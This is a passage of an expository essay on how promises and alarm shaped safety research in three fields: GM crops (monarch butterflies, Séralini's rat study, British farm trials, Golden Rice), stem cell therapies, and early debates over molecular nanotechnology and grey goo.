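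The answers appeared in a set of papers in *PNAS* in 2001. Karen Oberhauser and colleagues found that between 15% and 62% of monarch caterpillars, depending on the region, were feeding while maize shed its pollen. Bt varieties covered 19% of North America's maize area. Even if every monarch grew up in a maize field and the 62% overlap applied everywhere, no more than about 12% (0.62 × 0.19) would be exposed to Bt pollen.

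To estimate how much pollen monarch caterpillars were exposed to, John Pleasants and colleagues counted the grains on milkweed leaves. They found an average of 171 per square centimetre inside maize fields and 14 two metres outside. Pollen from the most common Bt varieties had no acute effect at any density that caterpillars would meet in the field. Pollen from one variety, event 176, was harmful, but farmers planted little of that variety and it was being phased out. Mark Sears and colleagues combined the results and concluded that Bt maize pollen had a negligible effect on monarch populations.

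That conclusion was based on short exposures. Galen Dively and colleagues (2004) kept caterpillars on milkweed naturally dusted with pollen for as long as the crop shed pollen, and 23.7% fewer reached adulthood. They estimated the additional loss at 0.6% of the monarch population, which implies that about 2.5% of caterpillars were exposed.

| Assumptions | Caterpillars exposed | Loss among those exposed | Loss in the population |
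|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible exposure, with the death rate from Losey's laboratory | 12% | 44% | 5% |
| Short exposure to common varieties, *PNAS* 2001 | at most 12% | no acute effect | negligible |
| Exposure throughout pollen shed, Dively and colleagues 2004 | about 2.5% | 23.7% | 0.6% |

The first row combines assumptions that nobody thought realistic, yet its figure is still far below what the 1999 headlines implied. The third row shows why the work had to continue after 2001.

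European regulators use the same method in more detail. *EFSA is working to advance the environmental risk assessment* describes models that combine the death rate at each dose with the dose at each distance from the crop. In *A mathematical model of exposure of non-target Lepidoptera to Bt-maize pollen*, the worst-case estimate for two European butterflies was less than one death in 1,572. The toxicity data are the weak point. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that extremely susceptible species could be at risk and recommended keeping Bt maize 20 metres from protected habitats. But *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* notes that researchers have not identified any species that susceptible, largely because they have tested so few non-pest species.

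In the monarch case, alarm produced the needed research within about two years, but it may also have directed attention to the less dangerous of the two GM traits. Pleasants and Oberhauser later estimated that milkweed in the American Midwest declined by 58% between 1999 and 2010, largely because farmers sprayed glyphosate on herbicide-tolerant crops, and that the region produced 81% fewer monarchs as a result. Other ecologists dispute how much of the butterfly's decline this explains, but the estimated loss is far larger than any from pollen.

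### Séralini's rats, 2012 to 2019

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues at the University of Caen published a two-year study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Some rats ate a diet containing 11%, 22% or 33% NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize grown with or without Roundup. Others drank water containing Roundup. The study had nine treated groups and one control group for each sex, with ten rats in each group. Séralini's team reported earlier deaths and more tumours in treated animals, and photographs of rats with enormous tumours circulated worldwide. Journalists who wanted to see the paper early had to agree not to show it to other scientists.

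The groups were far too small to support the conclusion. Two of the ten control females died before the average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the worst treated group. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time in a single comparison (by a two-sided exact test), and with nine treated groups there were nine chances to find one. Larger doses did not consistently do more harm. The rats were Sprague-Dawley, a strain that often develops tumours in old age without treatment. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive, and another journal republished the paper in 2014.

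The European Commission asked for further research, which became the project G-TwYST. Its researchers ran two 90-day trials and a two-year trial of the same maize. They followed international guidelines for the cancer study, which call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. Steinberg and colleagues (2019) reported no adverse effects from the maize, whether or not farmers had sprayed it with Roundup. In the French project GMO90+, Coumoul and colleagues (2019) fed rats NK603 or a Bt maize for six months and also looked for changes in gene activity and in the chemistry of blood and urine. They found no biologically meaningful effect of either crop.

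Alarm again led to more safety research, this time with public money, and it also determined the topic. European toxicologists spent years on a question that had become urgent because of a weak study. Neither project directly tested Roundup in drinking water, as part of Séralini's experiment had.

### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

The British government paid for a much larger experiment on how herbicide-tolerant crops affect farmland wildlife, a question both camps had argued about with little data. Between 2000 and 2002 researchers sowed beet, maize and spring oilseed rape, using about 60 fields of each crop. They planted a GM variety on one half of every field and a conventional variety on the other. Farmers sprayed the GM half with the herbicide it tolerated and managed the other half as usual. Both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, so researchers could compare them directly.

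The results, published in 2003, differed by crop. In GM beet and rape, the weight of weeds and the number of seeds they shed were between a sixth and a third of those in the conventional halves. Fewer weeds meant less food for wildlife, and researchers counted fewer butterflies in the GM halves. In GM maize, the weight of weeds late in the season was 82% higher than in the conventional halves, and weeds shed 87% more seed. Springtails, tiny soil animals that live on decaying matter, did better in the GM halves because the weeds there died later, when they were larger.

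Opponents could point to beet and oilseed rape and supporters to maize, but the differences came from the timing and strength of the herbicides. The results did not support the idea that inserting a gene itself harmed wildlife or that GM crops were generally better for it. The maize comparison was also flawed because most conventional maize farmers had used atrazine, a powerful herbicide that the European Union was about to ban. A later analysis found that GM maize would keep most of its advantage if conventional farmers stopped using atrazine.

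In March 2004 the government opposed growing the GM beet and rape and approved the maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The researchers had answered the trial's question and their results influenced policy, but no GM crop was grown commercially in Britain as a result.

### What received less attention

European public spending on GM safety research rose during the dispute over GM crops, which suggests that the dispute did not crowd out the research. The European Commission counted 81 projects on GM safety between 1985 and 2000, costing €70m, and 50 projects between 2001 and 2010, costing €200m. Average spending rose from under €5m a year to €20m, but the later total includes some work on uses of GM organisms, so the increase in safety research itself was smaller. In the United States, Congress required the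 Department of Agriculture in 1990 to reserve 1% of its biotechnology research money for risk assessment, and raised this to 2% in 2002. Even at 2%, the programme awarded only a few million dollars a year.

Torgersen and Schmidt (2013) argue in *Frames and comparators* that people debated GM crops mainly in terms of risks to health and the environment. Scientists therefore had to supply risk estimates, while economic objections were either ignored or restated as claims about risk.

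Herbicide resistance in weeds is the clearest example of a problem that received too little attention. If farmers spray one herbicide every year, the few weeds that survive it leave most of the seed. In 2000 farmers in Delaware found glyphosate-resistant horseweed in fields of GM soya, and resistance later appeared in other species. Critics had correctly warned that herbicides would fail against "superweeds", but they were largely wrong about the mechanism, since they mostly expected genes to escape from crops into wild relatives. Promoters did worse on this point, since Monsanto scientists had argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to evolve much resistance to glyphosate.

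US regulators acted early on Bt crops, requiring farmers who grew them to also plant refuges of ordinary crops, where insects without resistance could survive. The rare resistant insects would mostly mate with these susceptible ones, and a high enough dose of the toxin would kill their offspring. Tabashnik and colleagues (2013) reviewed 77 studies and found that resistance had made the crops less effective against some populations of five of 13 major pest species, up from one species in 2005. Resistance generally took longer to appear where refuges were plentiful. Scientists therefore had a workable method, and it failed mostly where farmers and regulators did not apply it.

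A 2016 review of more than 900 publications by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine supports this view of the priorities. Its committee found no persuasive evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones, but called resistant weeds a major agricultural problem and asked for more research on managing them. The committee also found no evidence that GM crops had affected the growth of food production, as The Common Reader's *The Dubious Virtue of Apostasy* notes.

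The quarrel may have contributed to the gaps, but it was probably not the main reason. Companies owned the seeds and could refuse to supply them to researchers. After Snow's sunflower results, two firms denied her the material she needed to continue. In 2009, 26 American insect specialists told regulators that the companies' licence terms prevented independent research on many important questions.

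Patents also held back research for poor countries, and would have done so even without public alarm about GM crops. According to Stone, a single GM crop depends on several patented techniques. Large companies could get all the rights they needed, but public laboratories usually could not, and universities had begun to license their discoveries exclusively to firms. His cassava laboratory had to avoid some techniques for this reason.

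### Europe's law on gene editing

European legislators have since tried to separate plants that need a risk assessment from those that do not. New genomic techniques, such as CRISPR, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes the regulation that the European Union adopted on 17 June 2026 for plants made with them. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced are in category 1, and breeders can treat them like ordinary plants once authorities have checked that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes are in category 2 and stay under the existing GM rules.

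At the European Parliament's request, the law excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or make insecticides from category 1, however small the genetic change (Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). The British field results and the monarch dispute involved these traits, so the exclusion fits the evidence better than a rule based only on how breeders made the plant. Public reaction remained divided. The law's lead negotiator in Parliament called it "a historic victory for Europe's farmers and Europe's future", while a statement carried in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force.

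### Golden Rice in the field and in court

Golden Rice spent two decades in development, and each camp explains the delay differently. Genetic Literacy Project's *Activists played 'no role' in delaying Golden Rice'?* (2016) disputes the claim that activists were not to blame. Research led by Stone, reported in SAPIENS, instead attributed the delay to the performance of the rice itself. The first version contained so little beta-carotene that Greenpeace calculated in 2001 that an adult would have to eat about nine kilograms of cooked rice a day. Researchers announced a version with up to 23 times as much in 2005, but breeders then had to move the trait into local varieties, and in 2014 the International Rice Research Institute reported disappointing yields. Protesters destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, but Stone's explanation still seems the better one for the years before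 2018.

*Biofortification* argues that the polarised GM debate had also narrowed research into whether Golden Rice could deliver vitamin A to malnourished people and whether they would accept it as food. In 2009 researchers showed that five healthy American adults efficiently converted the rice's beta-carotene to vitamin A. A 2012 study of Chinese schoolchildren also gave good results, but the journal retracted it in 2015 because the researchers had not properly told families that the rice was genetically modified. Neither study could show whether the rice would improve health in a community that lacked vitamin A.

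Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States accepted Golden Rice as safe in 2018. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed it there. In October 2022 Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia asked the Supreme Court for a writ of kalikasan, a Philippine legal remedy against serious environmental harm. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. The court cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about their impact, the Inquirer reports. From then on, opponents were clearly holding the rice back.

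No experiment can provide full certainty, so more safety research might never meet that standard. The monarch researchers had instead estimated a loss and asked whether it was large enough to matter. PhilRice appealed, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case (Manila Bulletin, *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo*, 2025).

Philippine regulators approved another GM rice in April 2026, with added iron and zinc. PhilRice expects it to supply up to 30% to 50% of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that Masipag wants cultivation suspended and the safety documents published, and that it blames malnutrition on poverty and rising prices. ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, reports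 in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that it and the industry group CropLife held a two-day event for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. The programme included talks on the safety of GM crops and a visit to a seed plant.

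## Stem cells from 1998 to today

Opponents of GM crops mostly argued that the crops would do harm. Many opponents of stem cell research objected instead to how scientists obtained the cells, and would have done so even if every treatment had been safe.

A stem cell can copy itself and turn into more specialised cells. Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days after fertilisation, when it is a hollow ball of 100 to 200 cells. They are pluripotent, meaning they can become any type of cell in the body, and they multiply almost without limit in a dish. In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin grew the first human embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that each descend from one embryo), using embryos left over from fertility treatment.

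Removing the cells destroys the embryo. People who believe that a human being has full moral worth from fertilisation regard this as killing. Supporters replied that a five-day embryo has no nerve cells, and that clinics would have discarded these embryos anyway. Cloning made the dispute worse. Researchers hoped to put the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed, and take stem cells from the resulting embryo, which would match the patient's tissues. If a doctor put such an embryo into a womb, it might develop into a cloned baby.

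Induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells avoid the problem because making them requires neither embryos nor eggs. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported that adding four genes to mouse skin cells returned them to an embryo-like state. Human iPS cells followed in 2007.

### Hope and fear in the British debate

In August 2000 a British expert committee under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended allowing research on embryos, including cloned ones, to study and treat disease. The House of Commons agreed in December. *Forecasting science futures* (Kitzinger and Williams, 2005) analysed 55 newspaper items and eight television bulletins from the days around the two events. Supporters spoke of a medical revolution, while opponents warned that the change would open the floodgates to cloned babies. Supporters got about 13 minutes of airtime and opponents about 11.

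Supporters still had the advantage, partly because of how they used the word "hope". It appeared 41 times in connection with embryonic stem cells, and newspapers questioned it only twice, in passing. A scientist who would not predict a cure could still offer hope of one. Supporters also adjusted their claims to suit the argument. On 17 August the *Sun* reported that the fertility specialist Robert Winston had said scientists would soon be able to grow whole organs. On the same day the *Express*, which also backed the research, reassured its readers that this was a long way off. Supporters dismissed hopes for adult stem cells, which might have made embryo research unnecessary, as "just that—hopes".

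To keep fear low, supporters portrayed their opponents as irrational. Every explicit reference to science fiction in the sample came from people attributing such fantasies to the opponents. Journalists reserved the word "expert" for scientists and doctors who backed the report.

Kitzinger and Williams also noticed that hardly anyone discussed health risks. This fits the idea that a quarrel crowds safety questions out of public debate, although Parliament was voting on the use of embryos, not on a treatment. They did not examine whether laboratories neglected those risks too.

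### From the 2001 funding decision to Proposition 71

Since 1996, the US Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroyed embryos. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support work on existing embryonic lines, but not on new ones. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* identifies this announcement as a primary trigger of the long controversy that followed. Bush later vetoed two bills that would have overturned the restrictions, and President Barack Obama lifted them in 2009.

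Californian campaigners responded with Proposition 71, which voters passed in November 2004 and which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for a stem cell research agency. Its official title included the words "Research and Cures", and according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Hype and Hope*, scientists led the way in talking about "life-saving cures". More than a decade later, the agency's spokesman admitted in KQED's *Stem Cells* that the advertising had overpromised. None of the agency's research had yet produced an approved therapy, and people kept asking him where the cures were. The promise of cures had become a requirement, as van Lente's cycle predicts, but voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion in 2020 even though it had not met that requirement.

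Timothy Caulfield, a health law scholar at the University of Alberta, told KQED that people "had to make bold statements" to counteract those who wanted strict laws against the research. *Challenging Reward Structures and Organizational Cultures that Propagate Stem Cell Hyperbole* (Trinh and Turner, 2025) also describes exaggeration as a political tool where the morality of the research is in dispute. Events in California fit this account, since the restriction came before the campaign for cures.

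There is less evidence that promises caused the warnings. The main objection to destroying embryos did not depend on whether the cells would cure anyone, and many opponents argued that adult stem cells were more useful. Neither argument was criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts promoters' inflated claims. Warnings about cloned babies did rely on such claims, as the case of Hwang Woo-suk shows.

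In 2004 Hwang, a scientist at Seoul National University, announced in *Science* that he had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's bioethics council, responded that the age of human cloning had apparently arrived, and called for a ban. In a second paper, in 2005, Hwang claimed 11 more stem cell lines, matched to patients. By January 2006 his university had established that he had fabricated the results, and *Science* retracted both papers. He had also used eggs from junior members of his laboratory. Supporters and opponents had spent almost two years arguing about fabricated results. *Questioning Hype, Rescuing Hope?*, Kitzinger's 2008 study of the scandal, describes how hopeful predictions returned afterwards.

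### Tumours, mutations and rejection

The main technical dangers are the same whether the cells come from an embryo or from a patient's skin. Manufacturers turn pluripotent cells into specialised cells, such as nerve or heart muscle cells, before doctors transplant them. Any cells that fail to specialise may keep dividing in the patient and form a teratoma, a tumour containing a mix of tissues such as hair, muscle and gut. Pluripotent cells form teratomas so reliably that laboratories inject them into mice to prove that they are pluripotent.

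Even if only one cell in 100,000 stayed undifferentiated, a dose of ten million would contain a hundred such cells. Manufacturers look for them by measuring genes that are active only in pluripotent cells, and they check the test's sensitivity by adding known numbers of pluripotent cells to a clean batch. They also inject the product into mice without a working immune system, which cannot reject human cells, and check for tumours over several months. According to *Clinical translation of stem cell therapy for spinal cord injury still premature*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concentrates on limiting leftover cells and on choosing animals that can predict what will happen in people. Finding no tumours in mice is not conclusive, because embryonic stem cells seem to form tumours more readily in the species they came from.

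Mutations are a separate danger, because even fully specialised cells can carry them. Cells make copying errors when they divide, and most do nothing. But if an error helps a cell survive or divide faster, its descendants can outgrow the other cells in the dish, and the same advantage can promote cancer in a patient. In 2011 the International Stem Cell Initiative, a research consortium, reported on 125 embryonic and 11 induced stem cell lines from 38 laboratories. About a fifth had gained extra copies of a piece of chromosome 20 containing a gene that protects cells from dying.

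Laboratories can see large changes by examining chromosomes under a microscope, but need DNA sequencing to find small ones. They can reduce the risk by freezing cells early and letting them divide fewer times. Some papers reported that one type of adult stem cell had turned cancerous in culture. European experts then met, and in 2011 they recommended fewer divisions and slower growth for these cells, as *Genetic Stability of Mesenchymal Stromal Cells for Regenerative Medicine Applications* explains. Researchers traced the reports to stray cancer cells in the dishes, and journals retracted some of the papers, but the false alarm had led to sensible precautions.

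Immune rejection happens when a patient's white blood cells recognise proteins on the transplanted cells as foreign and attack. Doctors can compare the tissue types of donor and patient, mix the patient's white cells with the graft in a dish, and monitor the patient's blood for antibodies after the transplant. They can prevent rejection with drugs, but these weaken the patient's defences against infections and cancer, including any tumour that grows from the graft. Cells made from the patient's own skin should largely avoid rejection, but each patient then needs a new cell line, which has to go through all the tests for mutations and leftover stem cells.

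### A tumour in a boy treated in Moscow

*Donor-Derived Brain Tumor Following Neural Stem Cell Transplantation* (Amariglio, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2009) described an Israeli boy with ataxia telangiectasia, an inherited disease that damages the brain and the immune system. His parents took him to Moscow three times between 2001 and 2004, and doctors there injected neural stem cells from aborted fetuses into his brain and spinal fluid. In 2005, when he was 13, he developed headaches, and scans showed growths next to his brain stem and at the base of his spine. Surgeons removed the spinal growth in 2006.

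The disease makes DNA unstable, so unfamiliar DNA in the tumour could have come from the boy's own cells. Amariglio and colleagues therefore used several independent tests. The tumour contained female cells. Both of the boy's copies of one gene were defective, but isolated tumour cells had only the normal version. Their tissue types showed that they came from at least two donors.

The tumour grew slowly and did not look malignant. Since the cells were fetal, the case doesn't show what leftover embryonic cells would do, and the boy's weak immune system may have helped the fetal cells survive. One case is also too few to estimate how often such tumours occur. But it proved that transplanted stem cells could form a tumour in a person, a danger researchers had known mainly from animals.

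### Two interrupted trials

In January 2009 the FDA allowed the Californian company Geron to run the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells. Geron had turned the stem cells into cells that insulate nerve fibres, and wanted to inject these into people with recent spinal cord injuries. That August, before any patient had received the cells, the FDA put the trial on hold because a new study had found more small cysts in treated animals. Geron developed better purity tests and did another animal study. The FDA lifted the hold in July 2010, and the first patient received the cells in October.

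Geron abandoned the work in November 2011, after enrolling only five patients, to save money for its cancer drugs. Doctors who followed the patients for ten years reported no unexpected serious harm from the cells. Supporters of adult stem cells took the decision as an opportunity. Their paper *The king is dead, long live the king* (2011) called embryonic therapy "extremely immature" and presented their own field as the successor.

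The first trial of induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells stopped for a different reason, a safety concern. In September 2014 Masayo Takahashi's team at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, gave a woman with an eye disease a sheet of retinal cells made from her own skin. A year later her sight was neither better nor worse. In 2015 the team paused the trial before treating a second patient, because that patient's iPS cells had mutations not found in the original skin cells. Nobody knew whether these mutations could cause cancer. Changes in Japanese regulation and the cost of preparing cells for one person at a time were also reasons not to continue as planned.

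In 2016 a Japanese health ministry research team advised against transplanting cells with mutations that could be linked to cancer, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. When transplants resumed in 2017, Takahashi's team used cells from a donor with a matching tissue type. This allowed one well-tested line to serve many patients, but it raised the risk of rejection.

### Promises after the embryo dispute faded

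If opposition was the main reason for the exaggerated promises, they should have become rarer once the embryo dispute quietened down. A 2015 study by Kalina Kamenova and Caulfield, summarised in EuroStemCell's *Ethics to Hype*, offers a partial test. They examined 307 articles on stem cells and regenerative medicine in British, American and Canadian newspapers between 2010 and 2013. Only 1.6% focused on ethical issues, but 212 articles, or 69%, implied that treatments would arrive within five to ten years or sooner. Scientists supplied the timeline in 64% of those articles.

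By then, other things were evidently sustaining the promises. Trinh and Turner point to competition for grants, jobs and places in prestigious journals. Caulfield's own explanation is that the language of the embryo dispute lingered after the dispute had waned. The study can't show whether promises were even more common before 2010, so both explanations may be right. After Geron's withdrawal, newspapers stayed optimistic but printed more cautions and longer timelines.

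Commercial clinics used the promises made about stem cells to sell treatments with little or no scientific basis. Many inject cells from the patient's own fat or bone marrow, which avoids the embryo dispute and most immune rejection. In 2015 a Florida clinic injected such cells into both eyes of three women, who lost much or all of their sight. *Unproven stem cell interventions* reports multiple injuries and deaths worldwide, and a market that flourishes in the United States despite strict regulations. Leigh Turner counted 1,480 American businesses selling such treatments in 2021.

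In the University of Alberta's *Stop the hype*, Caulfield argues that years of exaggeration turned "stem cells" into a powerful marketing tool. The clinics probably harmed more people than the carefully regulated trials did. As with xenotransplantation, exaggerated promises led to harm without alarmism contributing.

### Whether the moral dispute delayed safety work

The strongest evidence of delay comes from the restrictions of 2001. Bush had spoken of more than 60 existing stem cell lines, but only about 20 became available to researchers. Scientists had grown these lines with mouse cells, and in 2005 a Californian team showed that human embryonic stem cells grown with animal products absorbed a foreign sugar that many people's antibodies attack. The older lines had also had more time to accumulate mutations. Federally funded scientists who wanted to study the safety of future treatments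 therefore had to use cells poorly suited to patients. As with the polyoma experiments on recombinant DNA, limits on research caused the delay.

Other safety work continued during the dispute or benefited from it. Britain set up its Stem Cell Bank in 2003, partly to reassure the public about where cell lines came from. According to MDDUS's *Hope not hype*, the bank also had to ensure that the lines were reproducible, tested and stable. California's stem cell agency, which existed because of the funding dispute, ran a grant round on immune rejection in 2010.

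Yamanaka has said that seeing an embryo under a microscope made him look for an alternative to destroying embryos. His method, which used four genes to turn adult cells into stem cells, reduced the problem of rejection but initially increased the risk of cancer. One of the genes can cause tumours, and the viruses that carried the genes left them permanently in the cells' DNA. About a fifth of the mice bred from some of these early stem cells developed tumours. Researchers have since found ways to reprogram cells without leaving the genes behind.

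Medicines regulators would have required tests for tumours whatever people thought about embryos. The FDA stopped Geron's trial because of cysts while a president who supported embryo research was in office. Geron also began its privately funded trial before any such trial began in Britain, where the law was more permissive. This suggests the American restrictions were not the main obstacle to reaching patients. They delayed some early research, but regulators still obtained most of the safety data needed for trials.

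### The stem cell society's guidelines

Leonard Zon, an American stem cell biologist, founded the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) in the early 2000s. *100 plus years of stem cell research* recounts that scientists then had no organised international forum for discussing how to regulate embryonic lines. The society's guidelines have included rules on public claims since 2016. ISSCR's *Communications* (2025) asks scientists to keep predictions about timelines and approvals "accurate, circumspect, and restrained". It also asks them not to highlight a better-looking secondary result when a trial misses its main goal, use patients' testimonials to promote unproven treatments, or call a treatment curative without evidence of complete or permanent relief.

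Under the same rules, scientists should also restrain alarm by contradicting suggestions that brain tissue grown in a dish is conscious. The rules therefore set a middle ground for public statements. But the society cannot punish a university or clinic that ignores them, and nine years after they first appeared, Trinh and Turner found that institutions rarely rewarded caution. Repeating the newspaper count would show whether scientists now give longer timelines.

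The latest revision, from August 2025, concerns only embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate early embryos. ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) now rules out growing them to the point where they might survive, a form of the ectogenesis that Haldane predicted in 1923. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, warn that specialist oversight could come too late if researchers divide such work among several projects.

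The ISSCR is also an advocate. In *Year in review 2025–2026*, its president Hideyuki Okano (2026) describes how it briefed the US Congress on the value of embryonic cells and organised responses when NIH asked for views on reducing reliance on them. The moral dispute over these cells has therefore not ended. The society's advocacy makes it a poor judge of whether a particular treatment is safe. That decision belongs to regulators, who can demand data and stop a trial.

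### Trial results and approvals in 2025 and 2026

Several small trials reported encouraging results in 2025. In a trial of nerve cells made from embryonic stem cells, none of 12 people with Parkinson's disease had serious side effects from the cells within 18 months. Vertex, an American drug company, gave people with type 1 diabetes insulin-producing cells grown from stem cells. Ten of the 12 who received the full dose at once no longer needed insulin after a year. One of the trial's 14 participants died of fungal meningitis, a known risk of drugs that prevent rejection.

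On 6 March 2026 Japan conditionally approved the first two medicines made from induced cells (Jiji Press, *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments*, 2026). ReHeart is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure, and Amchepry is made of nerve cells for Parkinson's disease. A woman in Osaka received the heart sheets on 29 September (News On Japan, *World's First iPS Cell Heart Surgery Performed in Osaka*), and the first Parkinson's patient had a transplant in Kyoto in October.

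Critics think the approvals came too soon. A stem cell scientist called the expert panel's decision premature in *Japan panel OK's 2 iPS cell therapies despite little data* (2026). In Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use*, the surgeon Hiroshi Kawaguchi objects that the trials had only seven or eight patients each and no randomised control groups. In 2015, Japan had conditionally approved an earlier heart treatment made from patients' own muscle cells, but in 2024 a government panel concluded that the maker had not shown that the treatment worked.

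In the Amchepry trial, doctors followed seven patients for two years and found no major side effects, and four patients improved, according to Georgia Asian Times' *First Parkinson's patient receives pioneering stem cell treatment in Japan* (2026). Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the cells. Seven patients without tumours are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only a tumour rate above about 35%, so for now most of the evidence that the risk is lower has to come from tests on mice and on the cells. The manufacturer, Sumitomo Pharma, plans to treat 20 to 30 more patients by March 2029 and has seven years to confirm that the treatment is safe and effective. If 30 more patients also remained free of tumours, the limit would fall to about 8%.

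## Grey goo and molecular manufacturing, 1986 to 2004

The most famous promises and warnings about nanotechnology concerned machines that nobody had built, unlike the stem cell debate, which concerned cells that researchers could grow and test. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, about the width of a few atoms, and most nanotechnology today consists of making materials and devices with parts up to about 100 nanometres across. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the word "nanotechnology" but meant something far more ambitious by it.

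### Assemblers and replicators

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed an "assembler", a programmable machine of molecular size. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing substances and letting them collide at random, so they have little control over where a new piece attaches to a large molecule. An assembler would instead hold a workpiece, bring a small reactive molecule to a chosen spot, let the two bond, and repeat. Drexler expected it to build almost any stable structure this way, including more assemblers.

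Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing was possible because living cells already contain molecular machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins small molecules in the order specified by a strand of RNA. Enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions, hold molecules together until they bond. Heat makes all these parts vibrate, yet some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion steps. Drexler proposed that engineers would first design new protein machines, then use them to build tougher ones out of materials such as diamond. Biology shows that programmable molecular machines can exist. But ribosomes make only proteins, and Drexler acknowledged that no cell makes diamond fibre, so the second step was an extrapolation.

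The economic promise depended on assemblers copying themselves. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who became Drexler's best-known critic, explained why in *Scientific American* in 2001. A single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a typical product. But if the assembler contained a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After 60 doublings, about a billion billion assemblers could together make the 30 grams in less than a thousandth of a second. Baum (2003) writes in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* that Drexler expected assemblers to lead to pollution-free manufacture of anything, something approaching immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system.

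The danger came from the same doubling. In Drexler's example, a replicator took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, so one machine would become about 69 billion (2³⁶) after ten hours. In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material long before. Machines that could feed on living things would have plenty of material. In a passage that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

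In 2000 Freitas checked the scenario against physics. He estimated that turning living matter into machines would give off about 100 megajoules of heat per kilogram. Replicators slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner. "A matter of days" is hard to reconcile with these figures, because converting the Earth's very roughly one trillion tonnes of living matter in three days would release heat at more than twice the rate at which sunlight reaches the planet. Freitas showed that researchers could study parts of even this scenario with existing methods, though he did not show that replicators would be harmless.

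Drexler made both the promise and the warning about assemblers, and derived them from the same premise, whereas with ectogenesis Haldane had made the promises and Huxley had mocked them. Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people "remake our world or destroy it". In 1986 he expected them within ten to fifty years, and he thought international competition made them almost inevitable. His warning was therefore also an argument for research. He reasoned that if someone was going to build assemblers anyway, the United States and its allies should study them vigorously.

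### Presidents, novelists and campaigners, 2000 to 2003

Large promises and large warnings about nanotechnology both reached a wide public in early 2000. In January President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal research programme. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of finding tumours only a few cells in size. The programme's launch document was titled "Shaping the world atom by atom". Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, writes that the idea of a new "trillion dollar industry" was what most attracted business groups and policy makers.

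In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired*. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology, unlike earlier weapons, could copy themselves and multiply out of control. He also argued that a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make them without rare materials or large facilities.

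Joy's essay is unusually direct evidence that boosterism feeds alarm, because he dated his own alarm to a meeting with a promoter. In 1998 he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which predicted that humans would gain near immortality by merging with machines. Joy had thought of such machines as science fiction, but he now accepted that they were a near-term possibility and felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. He was also persuaded that computers would be a million times more powerful by 2030, based on reports of rapid progress in molecular electronics, the attempt to make circuits from single molecules. Jones says that field has a long history of overpromising. Its most impressive results, by Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, later turned out to be fraudulent.

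Joy had called for "relinquishment", asking scientists to give up research on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), who promoted these technologies, replied in *Promise and Peril* that their development was inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in November 2002. Its villains are swarms of tiny, evolving robots, an idea that University of Toronto Magazine traces to Drexler's grey goo. Two months later the ETC Group, which had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, published *The Big Down* (2003). *The Big Down* presented nanotechnology as the next subject for public debate after GM crops. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group wanted a complete stop to research on molecular manufacturing (Drexler's later name for building with assemblers) and a moratorium on the commercial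 production of new nanomaterials.

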